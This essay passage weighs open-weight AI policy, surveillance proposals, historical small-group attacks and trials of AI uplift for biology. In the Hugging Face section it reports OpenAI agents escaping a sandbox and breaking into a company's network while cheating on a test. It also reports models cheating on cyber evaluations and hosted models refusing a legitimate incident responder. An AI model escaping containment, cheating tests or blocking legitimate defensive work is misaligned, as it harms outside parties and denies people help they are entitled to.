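Many of the signatories would make money from wide access. They include chip makers, cloud companies, developers of open models, investors, and firms that build products on other companies' models. Forlini (2026) notes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so more models mean more customers. OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to depend less on Nvidia, which could make users of open models Nvidia's main market. Replit, a software company that builds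 on other firms' models, told her that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

Google and OpenAI signed too, although both mainly sell closed models. Forlini suspects that OpenAI is worried about the government dictating which models companies may offer. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, which have non-profit missions, also signed, so commercial interest probably does not explain every signature.

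### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on its website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He thought that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

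He did ask for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and misaligned goals. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Testing would only work if it were global, and he thinks China might cooperate on reducing the risk of biological weapons because that is in its interest too. He also wants to keep powerful chips out of China and stop industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

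Amodei doubts the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where he fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He presents this as a worry for testers to examine and does not claim to have shown it.

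His post leaves open what should happen to a model that fails. If its developer may not publish the weights, the rule would amount to a ban on that model. Open models would probably fail more often than hosted models of the same ability, because testers would have to assume that some users will remove the safeguards. The signatories therefore have some reason to fear mandatory testing, even though Amodei opposes a general ban. But the higher failure rate would reflect a real difference in how well developers can control the two kinds of model.

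Anthropic's commercial interest is as clear as Nvidia's. It sells access to closed models, reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Cheap open models of similar quality threaten that business. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was among those who accused the company of using safety concerns to protect it, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on open-weight models would shield American companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. His opposition to a ban that would have helped Anthropic counts in his favour. However, the limits he supports on chips and distillation might also help the company, since they would slow its Chinese rivals.

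### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, a week before the letter, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's internal network. The agents took many thousands of actions and obtained passwords and other credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, and it did not yet know whose model the agents used.

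OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The models did harm outside the company even though OpenAI had kept the weights to itself, nobody had stolen them, and no customer had misused the models.

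The break-in supports the signatories' claim that closed models are not inherently safe. It may not be an isolated event, since Forlini reports that every model the UK's AI Security Institute has tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations. But it does not show that publishing the weights would have been safer. If the weights had been public, many other people could have run similar tests, some with even weaker precautions. The break-in is at least as good an argument for outside inspection of closed developers, which would not require anyone to give up control of the weights.

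Hugging Face's analysis of the attack is better evidence for open weights. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse, and first tried leading hosted models. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the attack data or credentials left Hugging Face's systems.

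Open weights helped a defender here when hosted models did not. However, Hugging Face is an unusual defender. It has the hardware and expertise to run a large model, which a small hospital may not. It also earns its money from open models and signed the July letter. A hosted provider could also have helped by giving verified investigators a less restricted version, but the investigators would then have had to send the stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised that, before an attack happens, other organisations vet a capable model they can run themselves.

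### States and large companies as the greater danger

Some people favour wide access on political grounds, because they think the powerful are more dangerous than the public. Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studies how societies collapse, made this case in "Agents of Doom", an essay for the BBC. He traces nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to one source, which Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) quotes as "secretive, unchecked, power". In Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he blames the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry rather than human nature. These groups are few in number but have armies or fortunes behind them, unlike Bostrom's five people working for a year.

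The historical record supports Kemp. Bostrom notes that there were 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak of the Cold War, and states owned all of them. In *Death by Government* (1994), the American political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. Other scholars think his figure is too high, but even half of it would be about 28,000 times the death toll of the 11 September attacks. Withholding a dangerous technology from the public and leaving it with governments therefore means trusting the party with a much worse record.

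But states did most of the killing partly because only they could. For most of history, murdering millions of people took soldiers, railways and officials, so we can learn little from that record about what a few people would do if they no longer needed them. Governments also have territory and leaders to lose, so other governments can deter them. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though luck played some part in that. A loner who does not care who dies may be impossible to deter.

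Giving more people a capability also makes an accident more likely. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) describes a hypothetical case in which 500 people can each destroy the world by pressing a button, and each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that none of them does so in a decade is 0.99^500, or less than 1 per cent. With nine holders, the present number of nuclear states, the same formula gives a 9 per cent chance of disaster per decade and about 60 per cent over a century. On these assumptions, restricting the button to a few holders delays disaster a great deal but is far from safe. The calculation also assumes that governments and private people are equally careful, and nobody knows whether that is right.

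Open weights would also probably do little to restrain a powerful state. A government can download the same model as its citizens and run it on far more computers, and it also has police and soldiers. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build a more powerful model than anyone else's and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. In the post on Anthropic's website, he suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Publishing other models would not prevent that. Open models could still help dissidents and journalists, who could run them privately without depending on a company that a government can threaten.

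When only a few companies hold the best models, a government can put pressure on them, as a dispute in early 2026 showed. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February after a fight over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI then urged their own companies to refuse the same demands, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* mentions reports that both companies were negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

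It is uncomfortable that a question about surveilling a whole population depended so much on a few executives, and one company's refusal is weak protection if its rivals accept. But Anthropic could refuse only because it controlled its model. If the weights had been public, the Pentagon would not have needed to ask. The dispute is a good argument for surveillance laws that bind the government whatever model it uses, but a less clear argument for open weights.

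### What it would cost to watch everyone

Fear of small actors could also concentrate far more power than any AI company has. Bostrom argues that if a technology let a few people kill millions with common materials, a general defence would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". In some scenarios, this surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invented the technology.

He has described one version of this, in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag", a kind of necklace with cameras pointing in several directions. AI would monitor the recordings in "freedom centers" and alert human officers to suspicious behaviour, according to Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity* reports his estimate that the tags would cost $140 each, and less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output in total. For eight billion people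 that comes to about $1.1 trillion, less than half of what governments already spend on their armed forces.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle than money. Suppose the system wrongly flags each person only once in a million days. With eight billion people, it would still produce 8,000 false alarms a day, or about 2.9 million a year. Even if it caught all of 100 real plotters in a year, only about one alarm in 29,000 would be genuine. Officers would either ignore most alarms, and so miss plots, or search millions of innocent people's homes. These numbers are invented, but any system that looks for very rare crimes among billions of people has this problem.

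The officers and their superiors would also have the power to follow every journalist, opposition politician and judge. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) warns that surveillance systems using AI already make a lasting, worldwide autocracy more likely. Democracies are also at risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) cites a European Parliament report on democratic governments that used spyware against their own citizens, and a study linking AI surveillance to self-censorship in several societies.

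Much stronger global governance, the other remedy Bostrom considers, would add to this danger. Foreign armies helped end some of the worst tyrannies of the twentieth century, including Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. If a world government became tyrannical, no foreign army could defeat it, and its people would have no other country to escape to.

Bostrom acknowledges "massive risks" in both remedies, and readers disagree about whether he recommends them. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of him, objects that he analyses surveillance without endorsing it all things considered. He does call the protection it offers a considerable reason in its favour, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. The essay argues that a panopticon, a system in which the authorities can watch everyone,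 would probably do more harm than good even if a black ball were coming. Such a state would not have to prevent pandemics to stay rich and powerful, and it might even start one to keep its position. The essay also argues that governments often fail to do what they know is best. For example, almost every country still pays farm subsidies, which economists have criticised for centuries.

The disagreement can be put as a rough comparison. Let p be the chance that a technology of this kind arrives, s the share of the resulting disasters that surveillance would prevent, t the extra chance of lasting tyranny that surveillance creates, and b how bad that tyranny would be compared with the devastation of civilisation. Surveillance is worth having only if

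p × s > t × b

If p is 20 per cent and surveillance would prevent half of the disasters, the left side is 10 per cent. Someone who thinks tyranny and devastation equally bad (b = 1) should accept surveillance only if it adds less than 10 percentage points to the chance of tyranny. But civilisation might recover from the death of 15 per cent of humanity within a few generations, while a worldwide tyranny with perfect surveillance might last for centuries. If that makes tyranny three times as bad as devastation, the limit falls to about 3 points. Nobody can estimate t well enough to be confident it is below either limit, and the record of governments that Kemp and Rummel describe is a reason to expect it to be high.

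One commenter on the essay suggests that the world might need strong surveillance of particular activities only until better defences exist. That would be less dangerous than a permanent system, provided those in charge gave it up afterwards. But emergency powers often outlast the emergency, and people who can watch all their opponents are well placed to hold on to those powers.

Bostrom also lists narrower measures, such as background checks on staff in some biological laboratories and licences for amateur genetic engineering. These affect thousands of people with unusual skills or equipment rather than everyone, so they produce far fewer false alarms and give officials much less power over ordinary life. But Bostrom's case for watching everyone depends on dangers that nobody has identified yet, and these measures don't protect against those.

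## What small groups have managed so far

How much surveillance or developer caution the world needs depends partly on how hard it is for a few people to cause mass death. People disagree about whether this difficulty will last, and both sides cite the same few cases. Some think that growing dangerous organisms and running a secret plot will stay hard whatever tools people have. Others think small groups have failed mainly because skill and equipment were scarce, and that both are becoming easier to get.

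| Case | People | Money | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshee food poisoning, 1984 | About a dozen, from a commune of several thousand | A rich commune, but a cheap plot | Keep voters at home in a county election | 751 people ill, no deaths |
| Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, 1990–95 | About a dozen leaders, with helpers, in a cult of thousands | Millions of dollars | Mass death, to hasten the apocalypse | No known human casualties |
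| Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack, 1995 | The same leaders | Millions of dollars | Kill commuters and disrupt an expected police raid | 13 deaths, about 6,000 people treated |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | One government scientist, according to the FBI | Little beyond access to a laboratory | Unknown | 5 deaths, 17 other people ill |
| ILOVEYOU worm, 2000 | One student | Almost none | Steal passwords | Tens of millions of infected computers, billions of dollars in estimated damage |

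The Rajneeshees, followers of an Indian guru, had settled in Oregon and wanted control of the county government. Some of them contaminated food in ten restaurants as a rehearsal for election day. They used a common bacterium that seldom kills, so their success is weak evidence about whether amateurs could cause mass death. But health officials at first blamed careless restaurant workers, and learned the truth only after the guru accused his own deputies a year later. Other attacks may have been mistaken for natural outbreaks, which would make the historical list incomplete.

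Onel de Guzman, a computing student in Manila, released the ILOVEYOU worm to steal passwords so he could get online without paying. It spread around the world within days. Damage estimates are rough because they are largely guesses about lost working time, but most are well above $1 billion, the threshold Casper and colleagues use for a major attack. Nobody is known to have died because of the worm. Kevin Kelly may be right that a lone person can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago, but the same is not true of economic damage.

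### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in the 1980s as a yoga school in Tokyo and became a cult that expected the end of the world. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, stood for parliament in 1990 with 24 of his followers. The campaign cost about $7 million and he won 1,783 votes, a result that strengthened his belief that ordinary people were not worth saving. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account of the weapons programmes that followed. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his team interviewed imprisoned members of the cult, some of them on death row.

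Aum Shinrikyo had far more people and money than a small actor. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* says it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* estimates its wealth at $1 billion. But the leaders did most of the weapons work themselves. They included a physicist, a physician, a chemist with a master's degree, and Seiichi Endo, a virologist who ran the biological programme.

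In 1990 the cult tried to make botulinum toxin, an extremely strong bacterial poison. Members sprayed the product from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. One member had slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. Three years later the cult tried to spread anthrax by spraying bacteria from the roof of one of its buildings, but the strain was one used in vaccines. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack in 1995.

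Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, thinks the biological programme had more than enough problems to explain its failure. The cult probably never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism. Even with one, its members would probably have struggled to grow it, and then to spread it without infecting themselves.

Aum had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. It released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and the two attacks killed 20 people, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Danzig explained there that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Endo, who had trained in virology, had little of that feel for bacteria. The cult made large amounts of sarin in the laboratory but still never got its factory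 to produce it. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, thought a few more years would have been enough to get the factory working.

The article *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996) claims that the subway attack could have caused tens of thousands of casualties if the sarin had been purer and released less crudely. That may be right, but casualties include the injured. Even if all of them had died, the toll would have been less than one ten-thousandth of Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation.

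Aum is good evidence that money and university degrees are not enough, but weaker evidence that the task is too hard for any small group, because many of the failures came from bad management. Danzig and colleagues found that Asahara had given authority and money to people badly placed to make technical decisions. The cult also preferred to make things it could have bought, partly to keep its secret. In 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid. A better-run group might avoid some of these mistakes, but it would still have to choose between keeping its plans secret and bringing in enough skilled people, a dilemma Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to face.

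They also warn against taking comfort from the failures. Before the subway attack, the cult had used or tried to use biological agents against six targets and chemical agents against eleven, and it kept going despite accidents and wasted money. According to Bleek, though, Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

The study is limited because its informants were recalling events from about twenty years earlier, in interviews that lasted an hour at most and that the researchers could not record. Endo did not take part. To avoid teaching terrorists anything, Danzig and colleagues also blurred some technical details and held back an appendix on how the cult made sarin, which suitable readers could request.

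### The anthrax letters

Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The FBI spent 600,000 hours on the case, and in 2010 the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008, so no court tested the evidence.

The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the FBI's scientific methods at the bureau's request. Its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. Genetic tests were consistent with an origin in a particular flask at the army laboratory, but some of the shared mutations could have arisen independently, and the Justice Department had overstated the link. The reviewers did not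 examine the ordinary police evidence and took no view on anyone's guilt.

They also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the attacker needed, or whether the work had taken a few days or several months, so we cannot judge from this case how hard such an attack is. If Ivins was guilty, the letters show what an insider with decades of experience and a state laboratory can do. There is no good evidence that an outsider made the powder at home, which would be much more alarming.

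### Skill that people learn by practice

People who think the difficulty will last strongly emphasise tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. A recipe tells a baker to knead the dough until it is elastic, but only someone who has made bread knows how that feels. Second Thoughts describes laboratory biology as a series of steps that are not hard to understand but each require dozens of small judgements. When a laboratory culture dies, a beginner may take weeks to find out why, or never find out.

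In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation at George Mason University, argues that the skill needed to make these weapons belongs to teams rather than individuals. She argues that it fades when people leave and spreads badly when managers keep specialists apart for secrecy. Her evidence comes largely from states, which had money and buildings and didn't have to hide from the police. When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the staff had written instructions and help from people who had done the work elsewhere, but they still needed about five years to succeed. Iraq's programme had a dictator's support but never got beyond crude weapons.

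Simpler weapons also depend on practised people. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, give the example of the Islamic State, the jihadist group that held much of Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s. Through trial and error, the group became very good at building car bombs. The bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its engineers had died.

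However, terrorists may face less difficulty than the evidence from states suggests. Governments wanted weapons in bulk that would survive storage and work reliably in war. A small group might accept a weapon that works once, and would not need tonnes of an agent that spread from person to person. In other ways a small group would find the work harder, since it has no experienced colleagues to ask and cannot fail openly for five years.

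Tacit knowledge may also be easier to replace than it sounds. In a 2025 paper for RAND, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that it consists of many smaller abilities, and that a person or an AI model could put many of these into words. They point to Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. He worked alone and had no training in chemistry, but built a large bomb using public information. His case shows that a patient person can teach himself more than experts might expect. But he worked with chemicals, which Danzig considers easier to master from instructions, and he killed most of his victims with guns.

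A plotter could also avoid having to learn some of the skills. Contract laboratories do experiments for paying customers. Aum refused this kind of help because it feared discovery. A group today would run the same risk if the laboratory asked what the work was for, but a much smaller one if it did not. Robots can carry out routine steps more consistently than a beginner, but somebody still has to notice when an experiment has failed and work out why. AI might help with that, and trials have begun to measure whether it does. None of these substitutes covers every step from idea to attack, but each may reduce the number of skilled people a group has to recruit.

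### What eighty years without a catastrophe show

No small actor has caused civilisation-scale harm in the roughly 80 years since the first atomic bombs. Under the statistical "rule of three", if something has not happened in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its probability in each trial is about 3 ÷ n. Treating each year as a trial gives an upper bound of about 3 ÷ 80, or 3.75 per cent a year.

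The rule comes from asking how high the yearly probability p could be before a clean record became very surprising. The chance of 80 years without an event is (1 − p)^80. Setting this at 5 per cent gives

(1 − p)^80 = 0.05

The solution is about 3.7 per cent. The shortcut comes close because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true probability had been higher, the chance of at least one catastrophe would have been more than 95 per cent.

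This is a weak guarantee. The record is consistent with zero risk, but also with a risk of 3.75 per cent a year, which would mean about a 68 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 30 years. It does show that large numbers of people have not had an easy way to cause one since 1945, but few people believed that they had.

The bound also assumes that the probability has been the same every year, which is false if the argument about capability diffusion is right. Suppose the yearly rate has doubled every decade. The same 80 quiet years then allow a rate of about 15 per cent a year in the latest decade, four times the original bound, because most of the earlier years were much safer and are weak evidence about the present. If the relevant tools have existed for only ten years, there are only ten years of evidence, and the upper bound rises to about 26 per cent. Even if the rate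 had been 0.3 attacks a year for the past five years, as in the invented example of 3 million capable people, the chance of having seen no attack yet would be about 22 per cent.

The historical record is also biased by selection, because if a small group had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record it. This bias is small for a catastrophe at Bostrom's threshold, which 85 per cent of people would survive, but for extinction the lack of past cases is, on its own, almost no evidence about the risk.

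Failed forecasts are a better argument for the sceptics. After Aum's attacks, several American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisits these predictions some 25 years after the cult was active, by which time no such attack had occurred. People who make the same forecast today should explain what has changed since the 1990s. Cheaper gene synthesis and AI are possible explanations.

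### Why many terrorism scholars expect gradual change

Scholars who study terrorist groups tend to doubt that AI will transform them quickly. In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Byman and Subrahmanian expect the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They say terrorists are conservative about technology because a new weapon that fails can waste scarce money, expose a network and embarrass the group. Even the 11 September hijackers combined two old methods, hijacking and suicide attacks. Like Pinker, Byman and Subrahmanian think many plots fail because the plotters are incompetent, and they expect AI to make lower-level attackers only modestly more competent.

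Broekaert and Clarke reach a similar view of the Islamic State. They divide a group's adoption of a technology into clumsy experiments, gradual improvement, a breakthrough and then a contest with the authorities. Islamic State supporters appear to be at an early stage with AI. They use it mostly for propaganda and translation, though some have asked chatbots about explosives. In June 2025 the magazine of the group's Afghan branch called AI a personal religious duty, then withdrew the claim, and its practical advice showed little understanding of the technology. Broekaert and Clarke think AI makes the worst possible attacks more severe but makes likely attacks only moderately more severe. They add that small gains in efficiency can build up.

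Groups that are slow to adopt a technology can catch up later. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) recalls that in 2007 he and his colleagues at West Point wondered why al-Qaeda was neglecting social media. Three years later, it was adopting social media in earnest. Fishman thinks that advanced violence is "democratizing", because AI raises the ability of people at the bottom as well as the top. He expects small groups to use drones that choose their own targets, probably within a few years. He works for a company that sells safety services to AI developers, which he discloses. He mainly has targeted attacks in mind, so even if he is right, they would be evidence that local harm is becoming easier to cause, not that small groups threaten civilisation.

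The scholars' strongest evidence concerns organisations with political aims and supporters to protect. Rees and Pinker also expect such groups to avoid using a disease that spreads. CSIS names cults, and individuals who hate society and want it to collapse, as the exceptions. These people matter most for civilisation-scale harm, and there are too few of them to study their habits with much confidence. Gradual change is therefore a sensible forecast for terrorism as a whole, but it is much less reassuring about the rare person who wants everyone dead.

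### Evidence that could settle the dispute

If the difficulty is lasting, people without laboratory training should keep failing at the same practical steps as tools improve, whereas if barriers are falling, each new group of beginners should get further than the last. Researchers could test this by giving similar volunteers the same harmless laboratory tasks every year, using the equipment and instruction on sale at the time. They could also measure how long a competent laboratory needs to repeat another's published work. If that time kept falling, text and machines would be replacing some of the skill that used to require practice.

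Records of failed plots would also help if they showed why each plot failed. When a plotter gives up because he can't grow the organism, that is evidence of a lasting technical difficulty. If he already had a working weapon when the police arrived, the failure is evidence of good policing and some luck. Broekaert and Clarke point out that many foiled plots never become public, so outside researchers see an incomplete and probably unrepresentative selection. Governments could publish the stage each plot reached without giving names or methods.

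Authorised testers could also place suspicious orders with contract laboratories and count how many accept them. If most refused, groups would still need skilled members of their own. If most accepted, Aum's failure would be a poor guide to what a similar cult could achieve now, because the new cult could buy some of the skill that Endo lacked.

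## How much AI adds to what a few people can do

A cult that wanted to repeat Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme today could ask an AI model about what Aum's members got wrong. Researchers have five main kinds of evidence on whether the answers would help. The table ranks them by how directly they bear on uplift.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials | Whether people with AI do better than similar people without it | What more skilled people or newer models could do |
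| Detected misuse | What real wrongdoers ask for, and sometimes what they achieve | How common misuse is, or what the same people would have managed without AI |
| Simulated attacks | Whether a model can carry out a long attack on a practice target | Whether it would succeed against people who fight back |
| Knowledge tests | What a model knows | Whether anyone could put the knowledge to use |
| Expert forecasts | What informed people believe about events that nobody can test | Whether they are right |

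A knowledge test takes days but a laboratory trial takes months, so the best evidence usually concerns models that companies have already replaced. Forecasts come last because they depend on the other four kinds of evidence, but they are the only kind that deals directly with civilisation-scale harm.

### Biology on paper

AI models now outscore most specialists on knowledge tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about why a laboratory experiment failed and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading virologists who took parts of the test averaged 22 per cent, while recent models scored between 55 and 61 per cent. Novices who could consult a model scored 28 per cent. This was higher than the experts' average but only about half the models' score, so the novices missed many of the correct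 answers the models could give.

The novices took part in a larger experiment, described in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model behind chatbots.) The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based tasks.

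Planning exercises are a little closer to a real plot. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had fewer critical failures. But a plan that scores well may still fail in the laboratory. In a 2024 pilot of basic laboratory work, Anthropic found no sign that AI helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested that practical skill might be less of an obstacle than many experts believe, but the pilot had only eight participants, too few to settle either point.

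For a release decision, the better comparison is with models that people can already use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that made this comparison. Novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either Beam or Moonshot's Kimi K3. Any difference between the groups would be an estimate of Beam's marginal risk, but only for planning, because nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

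### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on biology is a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience took part. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks resembling the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus, had no teacher and could try each task as often as they liked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

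The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) did so. With only nine successes, the one-person difference means very little. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

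Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, much higher than the rates they saw. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise in the success rate from about 7 to 12 per cent. Its finding of no significant difference therefore falls well short of showing that AI made no difference. A repeat would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

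Hong and colleagues combined all five of the trial's tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have moderately reduced the chance of success, but it is unlikely to have tripled it. They decided on this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. There were other signs of a small benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers monitored, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

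Small gains could compound over a long project. If an attack took five independent steps and AI made success at each 1.4 times as likely, the chance of completing all five would be 1.4^5, or about 5.4 times as high. But the steps are not independent, because someone who is good at one tends to be good at the next. The estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32. Participants in the trial also did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one continuous process, as they would in a real attack.

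### Bad advice or unpractised hands

The participants could use OpenAI's o3, among other models. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The two main explanations for why such a model did not help novices more are that they may have lacked the tacit knowledge that comes with practice, or that the models may have given them bad advice.

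Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the first explanation, since a video can show a movement that is hard to describe in words. SecureBio and RAND researchers found evidence for the second when they went through the participants' chat records and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right pieces and method before they touched any equipment. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group asked for the right pieces, but only 12 (21 per cent) succeeded. Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and measured against those 29, the success rate was 41 per cent.

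Much of what looked like clumsiness in the laboratory was therefore a wrong choice made beforehand. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 29 participants may have been more capable than the others anyway, so better advice might not have helped the others as much. SecureBio also had a view to defend, since its scientists argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that lack of laboratory experience is weak protection. Still, the notebooks are better evidence of what went wrong than the original count of requests.

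Newer models have not mastered laboratory work either. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading AI agents the records from 20 points at which a real laboratory had to choose its next experiment. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 40 per cent of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's decisions. The laboratory's choice may not have been the only good one, and each agent tried each task only once. Reilly and colleagues also found that one-sentence hints could bring out knowledge that the agents had failed to use. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint, but a novice might not know that one was needed.

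That suggests the trial may have studied the people with the least to gain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes the same point about users with some university training in biology, who can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, by a researcher in AI and bioengineering, argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter known viruses, but cannot invent a virus from nothing or remove the need for specialist supplies. However, even trained scientists may gain less from AI in the laboratory than in desk work. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

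### What forecasters expect

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The panel was made up of 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of novices would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent. Such large errors about a laboratory exercise in the experts' own field are a reason to be very cautious about their estimates of much rarer events.

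The panel also estimated the chance that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. This covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold difference. After the forecasters learned the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues then asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. The median rose to only 0.7 per cent, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and luck. An outbreak that killed 100,000 people would be terrible, but it would take about 12,000 of them to reach Bostrom's threshold.

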